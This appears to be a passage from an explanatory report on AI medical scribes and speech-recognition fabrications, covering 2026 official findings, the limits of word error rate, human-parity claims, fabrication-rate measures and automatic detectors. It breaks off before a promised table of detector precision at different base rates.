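Tools like Nabla's are called AI scribes or, in the British health service, ambient voice technology. The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences* reports that about 40% of British GPs say they have used one.

An AI scribe records a conversation, converts it into text and then generates a clinical note, letter or summary, according to *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* by England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB). The speech recogniser can introduce an error when it converts the recording into text. The software that writes the note can introduce another, even if the transcript is perfect.

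SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) gives an example of an error in the third step, from a study in which Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In one mock consultation, the clinician suggests a thumb spica, a type of splint, then decides on a wrist brace instead. One scribe's note recorded that the clinician had applied the splint. The recogniser needn't have mistranscribed anything, because the clinician did mention a splint. The scribe's error was to record a withdrawn suggestion as a completed treatment.

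Finding the source of an error usually requires the recording, the transcript and the finished note. An invented sentence that is in the transcript but not the recording came from the speech recogniser, while one that first appears in the note came from the note-writing software. Without the recording, a reviewer can still catch what the note-writing software added by comparing the note with the transcript, but can't tell a fabrication in the transcript from something the patient said.

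### What official bodies found in 2026

Most official findings about AI scribes concern finished notes, so they are weak evidence about speech recognition alone. Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, looked into scribes after patients complained of errors in their records. Its report, *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), combines a poll of 4,039 adults with 44 accounts from people who chose to respond to a separate survey. In the poll, 69% said they would be more comfortable with scribes if professionals clearly committed to checking the output.

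One of the patients, who also worked in healthcare, noticed a misdiagnosis in a summary, according to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, which draws on reporting by the Guardian. The test result was "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis, but the scribe left out "null". The error could have happened during transcription or summarisation, since either can drop a short word.

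The Next Web describes three other errors from Healthwatch's warning:

- One scribe replaced a drug with another that had a similar name. This looks like a mishearing, though note-writing software can also confuse similar names.
- A summary omitted a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine. Either the recogniser missed the instruction or the summary left it out.
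- A note recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. This is a fabrication, but the note alone doesn't show which step produced it.

The article says that nobody in these cases "was misled by a hallucinated fact", but the Prozac instruction is exactly that.

These cases show that serious errors reach patients' records, but not how often. People with a bad experience are more likely to send in a story, and patients may never see many of the errors. One person told Healthwatch that a letter to their GP was more accurate than earlier ones. Healthwatch says it's unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians who write their own notes.

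Ontario has more systematic evidence. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province had approved 20 suppliers of AI scribes. During the selection process, each supplier had run the same two recordings of simulated visits through its scribe, and medical professionals had assessed the notes. Every one of the 20 scribes made at least one type of error:

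- Nine fabricated information.
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two visits, and six did so in both.

Since each scribe produced two notes, the fabrications must have affected between 9 and 18 of the 40 notes, or 23% to 45%. The test used only two simulated visits, so this range isn't a reliable estimate for everyday practice. The results may also overstate the scribes' accuracy, because suppliers produced the notes on their own premises, unobserved. They had to declare that they hadn't edited the notes, but they could have processed a recording several times and submitted the best result.

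The audit says that the scribes "inaccurately transcribed" details, but the assessors judged finished notes. Some of the fabrications look more like note-writing errors than transcription errors. Several scribes added steps to the treatment plan that nobody had mentioned, such as blood tests or a referral for therapy. One note said "no masses found", although nobody in the recording discussed masses. Phrases like this are common in medical notes, which may be why the software added it. The wrong drug names could have come from either transcription or note-writing.

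The province's scoring system gave these errors little weight. Accuracy counted for 20 of the 530 points, or 4%, while having a presence in Ontario counted for 30%. Suppliers needed 371 points overall, with no minimum for accuracy, so a scribe could score zero on accuracy and still win approval. The approved suppliers averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

The findings apply to tools in use up to summer 2025, as participants point out in a communiqué from the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, and the products may have changed since then. The Auditor General of Ontario recommended giving accuracy more weight, setting a minimum score and making suppliers demonstrate their scribes live. The Auditor General also recommended that the software require doctors to confirm they had reviewed each note.

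The US Department of Veterans Affairs' Inspector General identified a patient safety risk that doesn't involve speech recognition. The *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) covers general chatbots that staff were using for patient care and documentation. When staff give a chatbot written information and ask for a note, any fabrication happens as the chatbot writes the note. FedScoop reports that weak governance limited the department's ability to monitor errors, while its separate trial of an AI scribe seemed to have more governance.

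In August 2026, Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published guidance on when a scribe counts as a medical device. According to The Next Web, a system that only transcribes speech doesn't count, but one that suggests a diagnosis or treatment may. The Ontario results show that this distinction can be hard to apply, because a scribe that adds a blood test nobody mentioned has in effect suggested one, even if its maker sells it only for taking notes.

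Hospitals may not yet have good ways to detect such errors. HSSIB found signs that the systems for reporting AI-related incidents are too immature to be relied on to identify new risks. It also found that national research and planning had focused more on saving time than on patient safety. It is investigating how scribes have harmed or could harm patients, and expects to publish the results in summer 2027.

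## How an average hides a rare, severe error

Koenecke and colleagues ask whether users should accept a system that is accurate on average if about 1% of its transcripts contain potentially harmful invented text. The answer depends on how often the system invents text and how much harm that text does. WER measures neither, so two systems with the same WER can carry very different risks.

### The argument from averaging

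The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. WER charges by the word. A ten-word invention costs as much as ten confusions of "a" with "the".
2. Harm doesn't depend on the number of words, as the lost "not" in the TED talk showed.
3. Fabrications are rare, so even long ones make up a small share of the words in a test set.
4. Two systems can therefore have the same WER even though one is much more likely to cause serious harm.

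The conclusion follows from the first two premises alone. The third explains why the problem is easy to miss, because a slight improvement on common words is enough to offset a few invented sentences in the average.

The same argument in symbols shows what WER assumes. For each kind of error, let n be the number of times it occurs, w the number of words WER charges for it and h the harm it does. With N reference words in the test set:

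WER = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + …) / N

total harm = n₁h₁ + n₂h₂ + …

Word error rate (WER) is guaranteed to rank systems by harm only if the harm an error does, h, is proportional to its length in words, w, so that a ten-word error does ten times as much harm as a one-word error.

WER also penalises leaving words out at least as heavily as replacing them with the same number of invented words, even though the invention is more likely to mislead a reader. Suppose a passing lorry drowns out ten words of speech. A recogniser that writes nothing gets ten deletions, while one that invents a ten-word sentence gets at most ten substitutions, and fewer if some of its words happen to match.

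### Two systems with the same score

Suppose two systems transcribe the same 1,000 utterances of 12 words each, or 12,000 words in all. System A makes 600 minor errors, such as "a" for "the". System B makes only 500 such errors, but it also adds an invented ten-word sentence to each of 10 utterances.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 600 | 500 |
| Invented sentences | 0 | 10 |
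| Words in invented sentences | 0 | 100 |
| Total errors | 600 | 600 |
| WER | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Utterances with any error, if minor errors fall at random | about 45% | about 40% |

Averaging the error rates of individual utterances instead of pooling the words also gives 5.0% for both systems, because all the utterances are the same length. System B does better on the share of utterances with any error, because its 100 invented words fall in ten utterances, while system A's 100 extra errors are spread over many. If system B made 499 minor errors instead of 500, it would also have a lower WER than system A.

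Which system is better depends on how much harm an invented sentence does. If a minor error does harm h and an invented sentence does harm H, the total harm is 600h for system A and 500h + 10H for system B, so system B is worse whenever H is more than ten times h. A sentence that adds a diabetes drug to a patient's history clearly exceeds that threshold. System B may still be the better choice if the invented sentences are only strings of filler words.

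The scores of individual utterances would distinguish the two systems, but averaging discards them. System B's ten bad utterances each have a WER of about 83% or more. System A's ten worst would probably have three or four errors each, which is a WER of 25% to 33%.

### How much fabrications added to Whisper's score

When a fabrication comes on top of an otherwise normal transcript, its effect on WER is easy to estimate:

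added WER = share of utterances with a fabrication × (words per fabrication / words per utterance)

For system B, this is 1% × 10/12, or 0.83 percentage points.

In Koenecke and colleagues' study of Whisper, the control group spoke about 16 words per segment and the speakers with aphasia about 12, for a total of about 188,900 reference words. If each fabrication were ten words long, the average of 156 fabrications per run would total 1,560 words and add about 0.8 percentage points to Whisper's WER.

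The estimate assumes ten words per fabrication because the paper doesn't give an average length. The paper prints 18 examples of harmful fabrications, ranging from three words to more than fifty. Their median is about ten words, but a few long ones pull the mean up to about 15, which would raise the estimate to 1.2 points. The researchers chose these examples for their content, so their lengths may not be typical.

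An effect of 0.8 points is much larger than the gaps between the top systems on the Open ASR Leaderboard. But someone who sees a WER of 5.8% instead of 5.0% can't tell whether the difference comes from invented sentences or from something as trivial as number formatting.

The effect shrinks quickly when fabrications are rarer and recordings are longer. Suppose a model fabricates ten words in one of every thousand medical visits, and each visit contains 1,500 words of speech. The fabrications would add less than 0.001 percentage points to WER.

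### Fabrications still raise the score

Critics of WER sometimes overstate their case. Frieske and Shi write that it cannot distinguish models that hallucinate from models that don't, and Koenecke and colleagues quote this with approval. But in Frieske and Shi's own results, the fabrication-prone model, trained on many different wrong transcripts, had a higher WER than the normally trained one on all four test sets, by 1.1 to 4.2 points. A developer choosing by WER would have rejected it, though without knowing why it did worse. Koenecke and colleagues also accept that fabrications raise WER by definition.

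WER is also a rough guide to which transcripts contain fabrications. Barański and colleagues measured this with AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen transcript with a fabrication scores worse than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. WER and most of the other text-based scores they tried had AUCs between 0.7 and 0.8.

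That is well above chance, but the scores of transcripts with and without fabrications still overlap heavily. Some transcripts with fabrications had a WER of only 6.25%, equivalent to one wrong word in sixteen, while many without fabrications had a higher WER. Barański and colleagues conclude that WER reliably detects fabrications only when the invented text is extremely long.

Sorting transcripts by WER can at least help people find those extreme cases. *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?* (2025), a study of speech recognition for older adults, printed ten of the 50 Dutch transcripts with the highest WER, all of them at 200% or more. Five of the ten had no clear connection to the reference in sound or meaning.

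Systems with a lower WER also tend to fabricate less. Among the seven recognisers that Barański and colleagues tested on difficult clips, the three with the lowest WER also had the three lowest fabrication rates. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.64, where 1 would mean an identical order. With only seven models, this could be chance, and some models with nearly equal WERs had quite different fabrication rates. Nvidia's Canary-1B-Flash had by far the highest WER, at 110.5%, but its fabrication rate was the middle one of the seven. It got stuck in loops more often than the others, which may explain much of its WER.

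The link between WER and fabrication could weaken as systems improve. Radford and colleagues found that larger versions of Whisper misheard steadily fewer words, but loops and complete fabrications were more persistent. Suppose system B cut its minor errors from 500 to 100 but kept its ten invented sentences. Its WER would fall from 5.0% to 1.7%, but it would be just as likely to invent a sentence. Invented words would grow from a sixth of its errors to half.

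### Recordings that tests leave out

WER is insensitive to the fabrications in a test set, and it can't measure those that the test set gives a system no chance to make. Silence and background noise are the obvious gap, because a clip without speech has no WER of its own. Such clips need a separate fabrication rate, like the one Wang and colleagues used. *AURA* (2026), which proposes a way to keep a speech model's output closer to the audio, also reports a separate rate. It treats WER on difficult speech as only an indirect test, because WER doesn't identify which words the model invented.

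Pooled WER could include silent clips, since any words the system wrote for them would be added to the total errors. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala cite an earlier experiment in which Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 40.3% of recordings without speech. If 100 silent clips were added to the 1,000 utterances in the example above, and a system wrote "thank you for watching" for 40 of them, its WER would rise by 1.3 points. If the clips were left out, its WER would not reflect these errors at all.

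A perfect score on speech doesn't rule out this kind of failure. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) used 80 short recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly. The researchers then added other sounds before the speech, after it or on both sides, because they had found that this triggers many fabrications. The spoken words stayed the same.

Routine cleaning of a test set can have a similar effect. When Barański and colleagues prepared their data for testing detection methods, they limited the test portion to clips longer than one second with at least three words. The fabrication rate was 22.6% in the test portion, compared with 33.6% in the training portion, which still had the very short clips. They had a good reason for the filter, to make the test more stable, but it removed some of the clips most likely to lead to fabrications.

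Long recordings test this better because they keep their pauses, but even there the effect on the average can be small. When Radford and colleagues turned on Whisper's filter for non-speech, the average WER across seven sets of long recordings, including talks, interviews and earnings calls, fell from 10.6% to 10.2%.

A test set can also hide ordinary errors if its recordings are too easy. On clean audiobook recordings, Whisper and an older model called wav2vec 2.0 both had a WER of 2.7%. On 13 other test sets, wav2vec 2.0 averaged 29.3% and Whisper 12.8%.

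### Averaging over speakers and data sets

An overall WER combines different people as well as different errors. If each group of speakers supplies a share s of the words, then:

overall WER = s₁ × WER₁ + s₂ × WER₂ + …

If a group that supplies 5% of the words has a WER of 30% and everyone else has a WER of 4%, the overall WER is only 5.3%.

Pooling by word also gives less weight to people who speak slowly. In the Whisper study, speakers with aphasia supplied 23 of the nearly 40 hours of audio but only about 34% of the words, and they had more fabrications per segment than the control group. If the invented passages were equally long in both groups, they would have raised the WER nearly twice as much for speakers with aphasia as for the control group. A pooled WER would be closer to the control group's.

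Cheng and colleagues point out that a single average treats differences between speakers as random noise that cancels out. To test this assumption, they ran four recognisers on five data sets with about 185,000 samples. The speakers included people with accents, aphasia or otherwise atypical speech. They used regression to estimate how much each score depended on the recogniser, the data set, the audio quality and the speaker's characteristics.

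Together, these factors explained 4.0% of the variation in WER but 29.0% of the variation in EmbER, a score that takes similarity of meaning into account. Cheng and colleagues conclude that WER hides disadvantages that EmbER reveals. The comparison is suggestive, but the percentages include the effects of the recogniser and the data set, so they don't isolate the effect of who was speaking. A few huge WERs from loops or very short clips could also obscure a real difference between groups.

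Their other main result, which is easier to interpret, comes from plotting each sample's average EmbER across the four recognisers against how much the recognisers disagreed. Atypical speech had high error and fairly low disagreement, meaning that all four systems tended to fail on the same recordings. A buyer who only compared systems with one another could easily miss this, because none would stand out. Samples from women and from people speaking a second language, groups that people might expect to be at a disadvantage, had lower error than average. The study didn't count fabrications, so it shows how averages can hide poor service to some speakers but not whether those speakers got more invented text.

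Word error rate (WER) can reveal gaps between groups of speakers if researchers report it for each group. *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription* (Mansfield, Ng and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of interviews in which the average WER of several commercial-grade systems was more than 80% higher for Black speakers than for white speakers.

Averages across data sets can hide similar trade-offs. When Radford and colleagues gave Whisper its own transcript of the preceding audio, its average WER on long recordings fell from 10.2% to 10.0%, but its WER on clips from *The Late Show with Stephen Colbert* rose from 4.61% to 6.16%.

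### Claims of human parity

Some of the best-known claims about speech recognition have rested on average WER. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) reported that a Microsoft system had matched professional transcribers on telephone conversations. They used two sets of recordings that NIST had chosen for a test in 2000. On the Switchboard set, in which strangers discussed an assigned topic, the system's WER was 5.8% and the transcribers' was 5.9%. On the CallHome set, in which friends and relatives talked freely, the system's WER was 11.0% and the transcribers' was 11.3%.

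To get the human figures, the researchers added the recordings to a weekly batch of work for a commercial transcription service without mentioning the experiment. One person transcribed each recording and another corrected the result. The figures are a fair measure of everyday professional work, but not of the best that people can do.

IBM researchers soon challenged the claim. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, had three people transcribe the same recordings independently and a fourth check their work. The best of the three had a WER of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. Choosing the best one afterwards overstates human accuracy, but even the worst of the three had WERs of 5.6% and 7.8% after checking. By this standard, Microsoft's system was fairly close to human accuracy on Switchboard and far from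 it on CallHome.

Saon and colleagues also noted that 36 of the 40 Switchboard speakers appeared in the standard training data, which could have given the systems an unfair advantage. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017) checked this for Microsoft's system. Its WER was 7.5% on the four new speakers and 5.9% on the others. But the human transcribers, who hadn't trained on any of the speakers, had almost the same gap, 7.7% against 6.0%, so the four new speakers were probably harder to understand.

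Even if the human benchmark was fair, equal totals didn't mean equal errors. Xiong and colleagues give this breakdown for CallHome, with rounded figures:

| Errors per 100 reference words | Microsoft's system | Professional transcribers |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutions | 6.5 | 4.1 |
| Deletions | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| Insertions | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Total | 11.1 | 11.3 |

For every 100 words of speech, the system wrote 7.9 wrong or extra words and the transcribers wrote 4.8, but the transcribers lost this advantage by leaving out more words. Xiong and colleagues suggest that people may prefer to leave out words they are unsure of, or that the transcribers were working under time pressure. WER counts a word left out from caution as an error, just as it counts a wrong word.

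Mansfield and colleagues later analysed the same transcripts in more detail. On CallHome, the system was 199% more likely than the transcribers to insert content words, such as nouns and verbs, and 80% more likely to misrecognise them. The system's insertions and deletions were more evenly balanced than the transcribers'. Mansfield and colleagues think this was probably because the system was tuned for the lowest WER.

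These results show that two sets of transcripts can have the same average error score and still differ in ways that matter to a reader, but not that Microsoft's system invented sentences. Its most frequent insertions were words like "a", "is" and "I", and many of the rarer ones came from mishearings such as "jazz exercise" for "jazzercise".

Stolcke and Droppo looked for differences between human and machine transcription errors and found few. The ten most common substitutions, deletions and insertions were largely the same short words for both. The main exception was that the system often wrote "uh-huh", which people say to encourage the other person to go on, when the speaker had said "uh", which people say when they want to keep talking themselves. This error accounted for only about 0.2 points of WER. Speakers who were hard for the system to transcribe were mostly hard for people too.

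The researchers also set up a quiz at a speech conference. Players saw the reference and two imperfect transcripts of one utterance, and had to pick the one a person had written. They were right 188 times out of 353, or 53%, which isn't significantly better than chance.

These tests were good at comparing typical errors but poor at finding rare ones. An invented ten-word sentence raises the count for each of its words by only about one, so it would never show up in a list of the ten most common insertions. Mansfield and colleagues add that the words on these lists are very common in English, which may be why they appear on both lists. The quiz had a similar limit. If one utterance in a hundred had contained a bizarre invention, the players would have seen only three or four, too few to change the result noticeably.

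A later version of the Microsoft paper, *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, describes the similarity as holding "in both quantitative and qualitative terms". The qualitative part relies on frequent errors, differences between speakers and people's difficulty in telling the transcripts apart. Yet the speaker data included two outliers on CallHome, where the system's WER was 11.0% overall but 37.5% for one person and 64.7% for another. Both shared a phone line with someone who talked much more, and the system assumed one speaker per line. They said so little that their results hardly affected the average.

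OpenAI made a more cautious claim for Whisper in 2022. Radford and colleagues compared it with five professional transcription services on 25 recordings of broadcasts, calls and meetings. The four services that relied entirely on people had a WER only a fraction of a percentage point lower than Whisper's. The fifth, which gave its transcribers computer assistance, had a WER 1.15 points lower. The paper concludes that Whisper's English transcription is "very close to human-level accuracy".

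The same paper describes many of Whisper's remaining errors as "decidedly non-human". They include repetition loops, missing words at the start or end of a passage, and transcripts unrelated to the audio. Radford and colleagues didn't report how often these errors occurred in the 25 recordings, or whether the human transcribers ever made similar ones.

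## Counting fabrications directly

Several groups of researchers have tried to count fabrications separately from word error rate (WER). They differ in how they recognise a fabrication and in what they divide the total by.

### Three rates, two of them with the same name

McCann Ramirez and colleagues count runs of consecutive wrong words:

fabrication rate = runs of N or more inserted or substituted words / hours of audio

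Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, instead count the transcripts that contain a fabrication. They call the result the hallucination error rate (HER):

HER = test examples with a fabrication in the output / all test examples

Other papers define HER differently. *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* divides the number of fabricated tokens by the number of tokens in the reference. *Robust Assamese Speech Recognition through Controlled Fine-Tuning of Whisper Models* (2026) also divides by the length of the reference, but warns that this can inflate the estimate when a system writes more than the speaker said.

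The choice makes a large difference. System B in the earlier example transcribed 1,000 utterances containing 12,000 words, which is about 80 minutes of speech at 150 words a minute. It added a ten-word sentence to ten of them. Suppose another system added a single 100-word passage instead. Counting each word as one token, the rates would be:

| Measure | Ten fabrications of 10 words | One fabrication of 100 words |
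|---|---|---|
| Runs of five or more wrong words per hour | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| HER, by example | 1% | 0.1% |
| HER, by token | 0.83% | 0.83% |

The token version is the part of WER that comes from invented words, so it can't distinguish one long fabrication from ten short ones. Counting examples does make that distinction, but the result depends on their length, because a longer recording has more chances to contain a fabrication. From here on, HER means the share of examples that contain a fabrication.

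McCann Ramirez and colleagues used their measure to compare AssemblyAI's Universal-1 with Whisper large-v3 and Nvidia's Canary-1B on 146 hours of English speech. Universal-1 had 41% fewer runs of five or more inserted or substituted words than the other two, which had similar numbers. Average WERs on a largely overlapping collection of recordings were much closer, at 7.6% for Universal-1, 8.1% for Canary and 8.4% for Whisper. Canary had slightly fewer long omissions than Universal-1.

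Universal-1's advantage grew with the length of the run, to more than 50% for runs of nine or more words. Some of that growth may be arithmetic. If each word had the same independent chance p of being wrong, the chance of N wrong words in a row would be pᴺ. Cutting p from 8.4% to 7.6% would then reduce single errors by about 10% but runs of five by about 39%. Real errors cluster, so this calculation doesn't predict the actual results, but a gap that widens with N doesn't prove that one system has a separate tendency to fabricate. AssemblyAI was also testing its own product, partly on recordings that outsiders can't obtain.

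### Equal error rates, unequal fabrication rates

Atwany and colleagues tested 20 models on recordings that ranged from audiobooks to air traffic control, with 1,000 randomly chosen examples from each data set. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, compared each transcript with the reference, without access to the audio, and labelled it "hallucination error", "non-hallucination error" or "no error".

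Some systems with almost the same WER had very different HERs. In the table, distil-small.en is a small, compressed version of Whisper, and Qwen2-Audio is a speech model with a full language model as its decoder.

| Recordings | System | WER | HER |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI (meetings) | Whisper large-v2 | 24.1% | 15.8% |
| AMI (meetings) | distil-small.en | 24.2% | 8.0% |
| SPGISpeech (earnings calls) | Qwen2-Audio | 4.6% | 2.7% |
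| SPGISpeech (earnings calls) | distil-small.en | 4.6% | 0.6% |

On 1,000 examples, these differences amount to 158 versus 80 transcripts and 27 versus 6, too large to attribute to chance. A single system's HER can also vary between sets of recordings on which its WER is similar. Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 18.8% on court speech and 19.2% on mock medical consultations, but its HER was 15.4% on the court speech and 4.5% on the consultations.

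A high WER can also exaggerate the problem. On air traffic control recordings, Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 65.3% and an HER of 17.6%. Much of that WER came from number formatting. One transcript from a smaller Whisper model gave a flight as "Lufthansa 4393" where the reference spelled out each digit. The transcript had a WER of 75%, but the judge labelled it "no error".

These figures depend on the judge, whose instructions define hallucination broadly. The definition includes "significant changes in the meaning", and one example in the prompt is a transcript that replaces paracetamol and rest with amoxicillin and immediate surgery. A lost "not" could therefore count as a hallucination, even though the system invented nothing. HER in this study therefore covers fabrications and some other serious errors.

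Changing the judge's instructions also changes the results. Atwany and colleagues tested a second prompt that gave the judge separate categories for mishearings, loops and grammatical errors. On AMI, the HERs became 14.3% for Whisper large-v2 and 10.9% for distil-small.en, so the gap shrank from 7.8 points to 3.4. On SPGISpeech, distil-small.en rose to 1.0% while Qwen2-Audio stayed at 2.7%. However, the paper reports identical HERs for Qwen2-Audio under both prompts on all 13 data sets, so one set of figures is probably a copy of the other.

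To check the judge, the researchers had two people label each of 500 transcripts. The two people agreed on 71% of them, and GPT-4o mini agreed with one of the people on 60%. The paper calls this good agreement, but there are several reasons for caution:

- These are raw percentages, which include agreement by luck. With only three labels to choose from, that could be a large part of the total.
- Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed with GPT-4o mini on 78% of the transcripts but with the person on only 59%. The two language models may share the same mistakes.
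- Every transcript in the check had a WER above 60%, and the researchers had shuffled 50 of them to create artificial fabrications. The check says little about the judge's accuracy on mostly correct transcripts, which are typical of SPGISpeech.

An imperfect judge can still rank systems correctly. Let recall be the share of real fabrications that it catches, and the false-alarm rate be the share of other transcripts that it wrongly flags. Then:

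measured HER = recall × true HER + false-alarm rate × (1 − true HER)

If the judge has the same recall and false-alarm rate on both systems, and its recall is higher than its false-alarm rate, its mistakes shrink the gap between the systems but don't reverse it. A false gap can appear only if the judge's error rates differ between the systems, for example because one system's mishearings look more like inventions in the transcript. The change between prompts suggests that this happened to some extent on AMI. The AMI result is decent evidence that two systems with the same WER can fail in different ways, but poor evidence that one fabricates twice as often as the other.

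### A formula in place of the judge

Koudounas, La Quatra and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Benchmark for Speech Foundation Models*, object that a language model used as a judge can itself hallucinate. Their benchmark, SHALLOW, instead calculates four scores for each transcript, covering words, sounds, grammar and meaning. The score for words, called the lexical score, is meant to capture invented content:

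lexical score = 0.5 × insertions + 0.3 × substitutions + 0.2 × deletions

Insertions are measured as a share of the words in the hypothesis, and substitutions and deletions as shares of the words in the reference. Insertions get the most weight because they usually have the least basis in the audio.

Koudounas and colleagues ran 12 models on ten data sets. Whisper large-v3 and Canary had almost the same average WER, 14.20% and 14.26%, but Whisper's lexical score was 6.74 out of 100 and Canary's was 5.43. They conclude that Canary fabricates fewer words, while Whisper is slightly better at preserving meaning.

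About three-fifths of the lexical gap comes from one data set, GigaSpeech, which contains audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube videos. Whisper scored 13.41 on it and Canary 5.31, though their WERs were again nearly equal. One possible reason is that a transcript gets the maximum lexical score if the reference has no words and the system writes anything but a filler such as "uhm". A system that wrote text over music or noise would do much worse, so the gap could reflect real fabrications on a small number of clips.

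For ordinary speech, though, the lexical score is a poor measure of fabrication because it uses the same three counts as WER. Koudounas and colleagues tested their scores on 1,050 pairs of sentences, with errors that GPT-4o had written as instructed. The lexical score had a correlation of 0.98 with WER, so the two ranked the pairs almost identically. The score for meaning had a correlation of only 0.15 with WER.

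Two of the pairs show the weakness. In one, the hypothesis adds "with magical stones" to a sentence about people playing chess outside, and its lexical score is 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other, "They joined us for dinner" becomes "They came over to eat with us", which invents nothing of substance but has a higher lexical score, 0.38. The score for meaning ranks them correctly, with 0.29 for the magical stones and 0.17 for the dinner.

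The study's main finding about WER is that the four scores follow it closely when WER is low and much less closely when it is high. A low WER can still hide a serious error, since a few exceptions barely affect a correlation, which mostly reflects common cases. In one of SHALLOW's medical examples, the transcript changes "I can not rotate my neck" to "I can rotate my neck". Its WER is about 16% and its lexical score only 3.33 out of 100, but its score for meaning is 60.79.

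The four scores also diverge on bad transcripts. At WERs of 10% to 30%, they mostly rise and fall together, with correlations above 0.80. At a WER of 90%, the correlation between the lexical score and the meaning score is below −0.45, so transcripts that do worse on one tend to do better on the other. The weights may help explain this. A blank transcript loses all the meaning but has a lexical score of only 0.2. A transcript that keeps every spoken word and adds as many invented ones has the same WER, 100%, and a slightly worse lexical score, 0.25, though it may preserve more of the meaning.

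### Human labels on difficult recordings

A formula or a judge that reads only text cannot check what the speaker said, so for HALAS, Barański and colleagues paid ten annotators to listen to recordings. These came from a collection of earnings calls with speakers from 27 countries, which was divided into 57,390 segments. The researchers ran seven recognisers on every segment, compared the transcripts, and chose segments where the systems disagreed most, expecting these to contain the most fabrications.

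Two annotators labeled each clip independently, and a third settled disagreements. The first two had a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. This is much stronger evidence of reliable labels than the 71% raw agreement in Atwany and colleagues' check, although the two studies used different material and categories.

The final set has 3,611 clips. The share with a fabrication ranged from 21% for CrisperWhisper, a modified version of Whisper, to more than 40% for Whisper large-v2. According to the paper, these rates are far higher than a typical user would see because the researchers chose difficult clips.

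The labels give a minimum rate for the whole collection. Annotators marked errors in 858 of Whisper large-v3's transcripts, which is 1.5% of all 57,390 even if the system fabricated nothing in the unchecked segments. Across the seven systems, the minimum ranges from 1.3% to 2.6%. The true rates could be much higher, since about 94% of the segments have no labels.

Many of the fabrications were short and predictable. On average, a system's ten most common phrases made up 55% of its fabrications, and its top 30 made up 75%. "You", "okay" and "thank you" appeared in the output of all seven systems. One could therefore check transcripts against a list of known phrases, but people on earnings calls do say "thank you", so a match alone is weak evidence of fabrication.

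GPT-4o mini, which graded severity for the study, rated as severe more than 25% of the fabrications by Whisper large-v3, CrisperWhisper and Nvidia's Parakeet, and more than 38% of those by Whisper large-v2 and both versions of Canary. It graded each case five times and usually gave the same grade, but this consistency doesn't show that people would agree with its grades.

### How well automatic detectors work

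Listening to every clip is expensive, and single text scores, such as WER or the meaning-based BERTScore, are only a rough guide to which transcripts contain fabrications. Researchers have therefore used the HALAS labels to test other automatic detectors. The usual measures are precision, the share of a detector's flags that are right, and recall, the share of real fabrications it catches. F1 combines them:

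F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Barański and colleagues tested language model judges and a classifier based on the internal state of Whisper's decoder. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026), Jasiński, Barański and colleagues used the same labels to build better detectors. All results below are for Whisper large-v3 on the HALAS test clips.

| Detector | Needs a reference transcript? | Precision | Recall | F1 |
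|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Yes | 30.1% | 62.6% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yes | 50.0% | 35.7% | 41.6% |
| Decoder state, three layers | No | 53.9% | 58.5% | 56.1% |
| Decoder state, whole sequence | No | 58.1% | 66.7% | 62.1% |
| Classifier combining text scores | Yes | 54.4% | 74.1% | 62.8% |
| Text scores and decoder state together | Yes | 71.0% | 65.7% | 68.3% |

GPT-4o mini used Atwany and colleagues' method here, so its row directly tests the judge that produced their HERs. Fewer than a third of its flags were correct. For comparison, a detector that flagged every clip would have an F1 of about 27%.

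Accuracy, the share of all clips a detector labels correctly, would be misleading here because only about 15.5% of Whisper's transcripts in this test contained a fabrication. Gemini 2.0 Flash had an accuracy of 84.5%, but a detector that never flagged anything would have had about the same accuracy.

Better prompts and newer models help. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, Jasiński and colleagues got an F1 of 49.3%. Adding a list of Whisper's known fabrications and some worked examples raised it to 58.7%. Without the reference transcript, F1 fell to 32.8%. The drop matters because hospitals and courts that use speech recognition have no reference transcripts for their recordings.

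The decoder's internal state is more useful in that situation, though only if the user can access it. The confidence values that Whisper already calculates for its own checks did much worse, with an F1 of 23.6%. About 12% of fabrications got past a text classifier, a language model judge and a decoder-state detector, and nearly all of these were single short words such as "was".

### When fabrications are rare

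Even a fairly good detector produces mostly false alarms if there is little to find. The share of transcripts that contain a fabrication is called the base rate. With b for the base rate:

precision = recall × b / (recall × b + false-alarm rate × (1 − b))

GPT-4o mini's published results imply a false-alarm rate of about 27%. If it checked 10,000 transcripts and 1% contained a fabrication, it would flag about 63 of those 100 transcripts but also about 2,670 of the other 9,900, so only about 2% of its flags would be correct.

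The same calculation gives false-alarm rates of about 9% for the whole-sequence decoder-state detector and 5% for the combined detector. This table shows how often each detector's flags would be right at different base rates:

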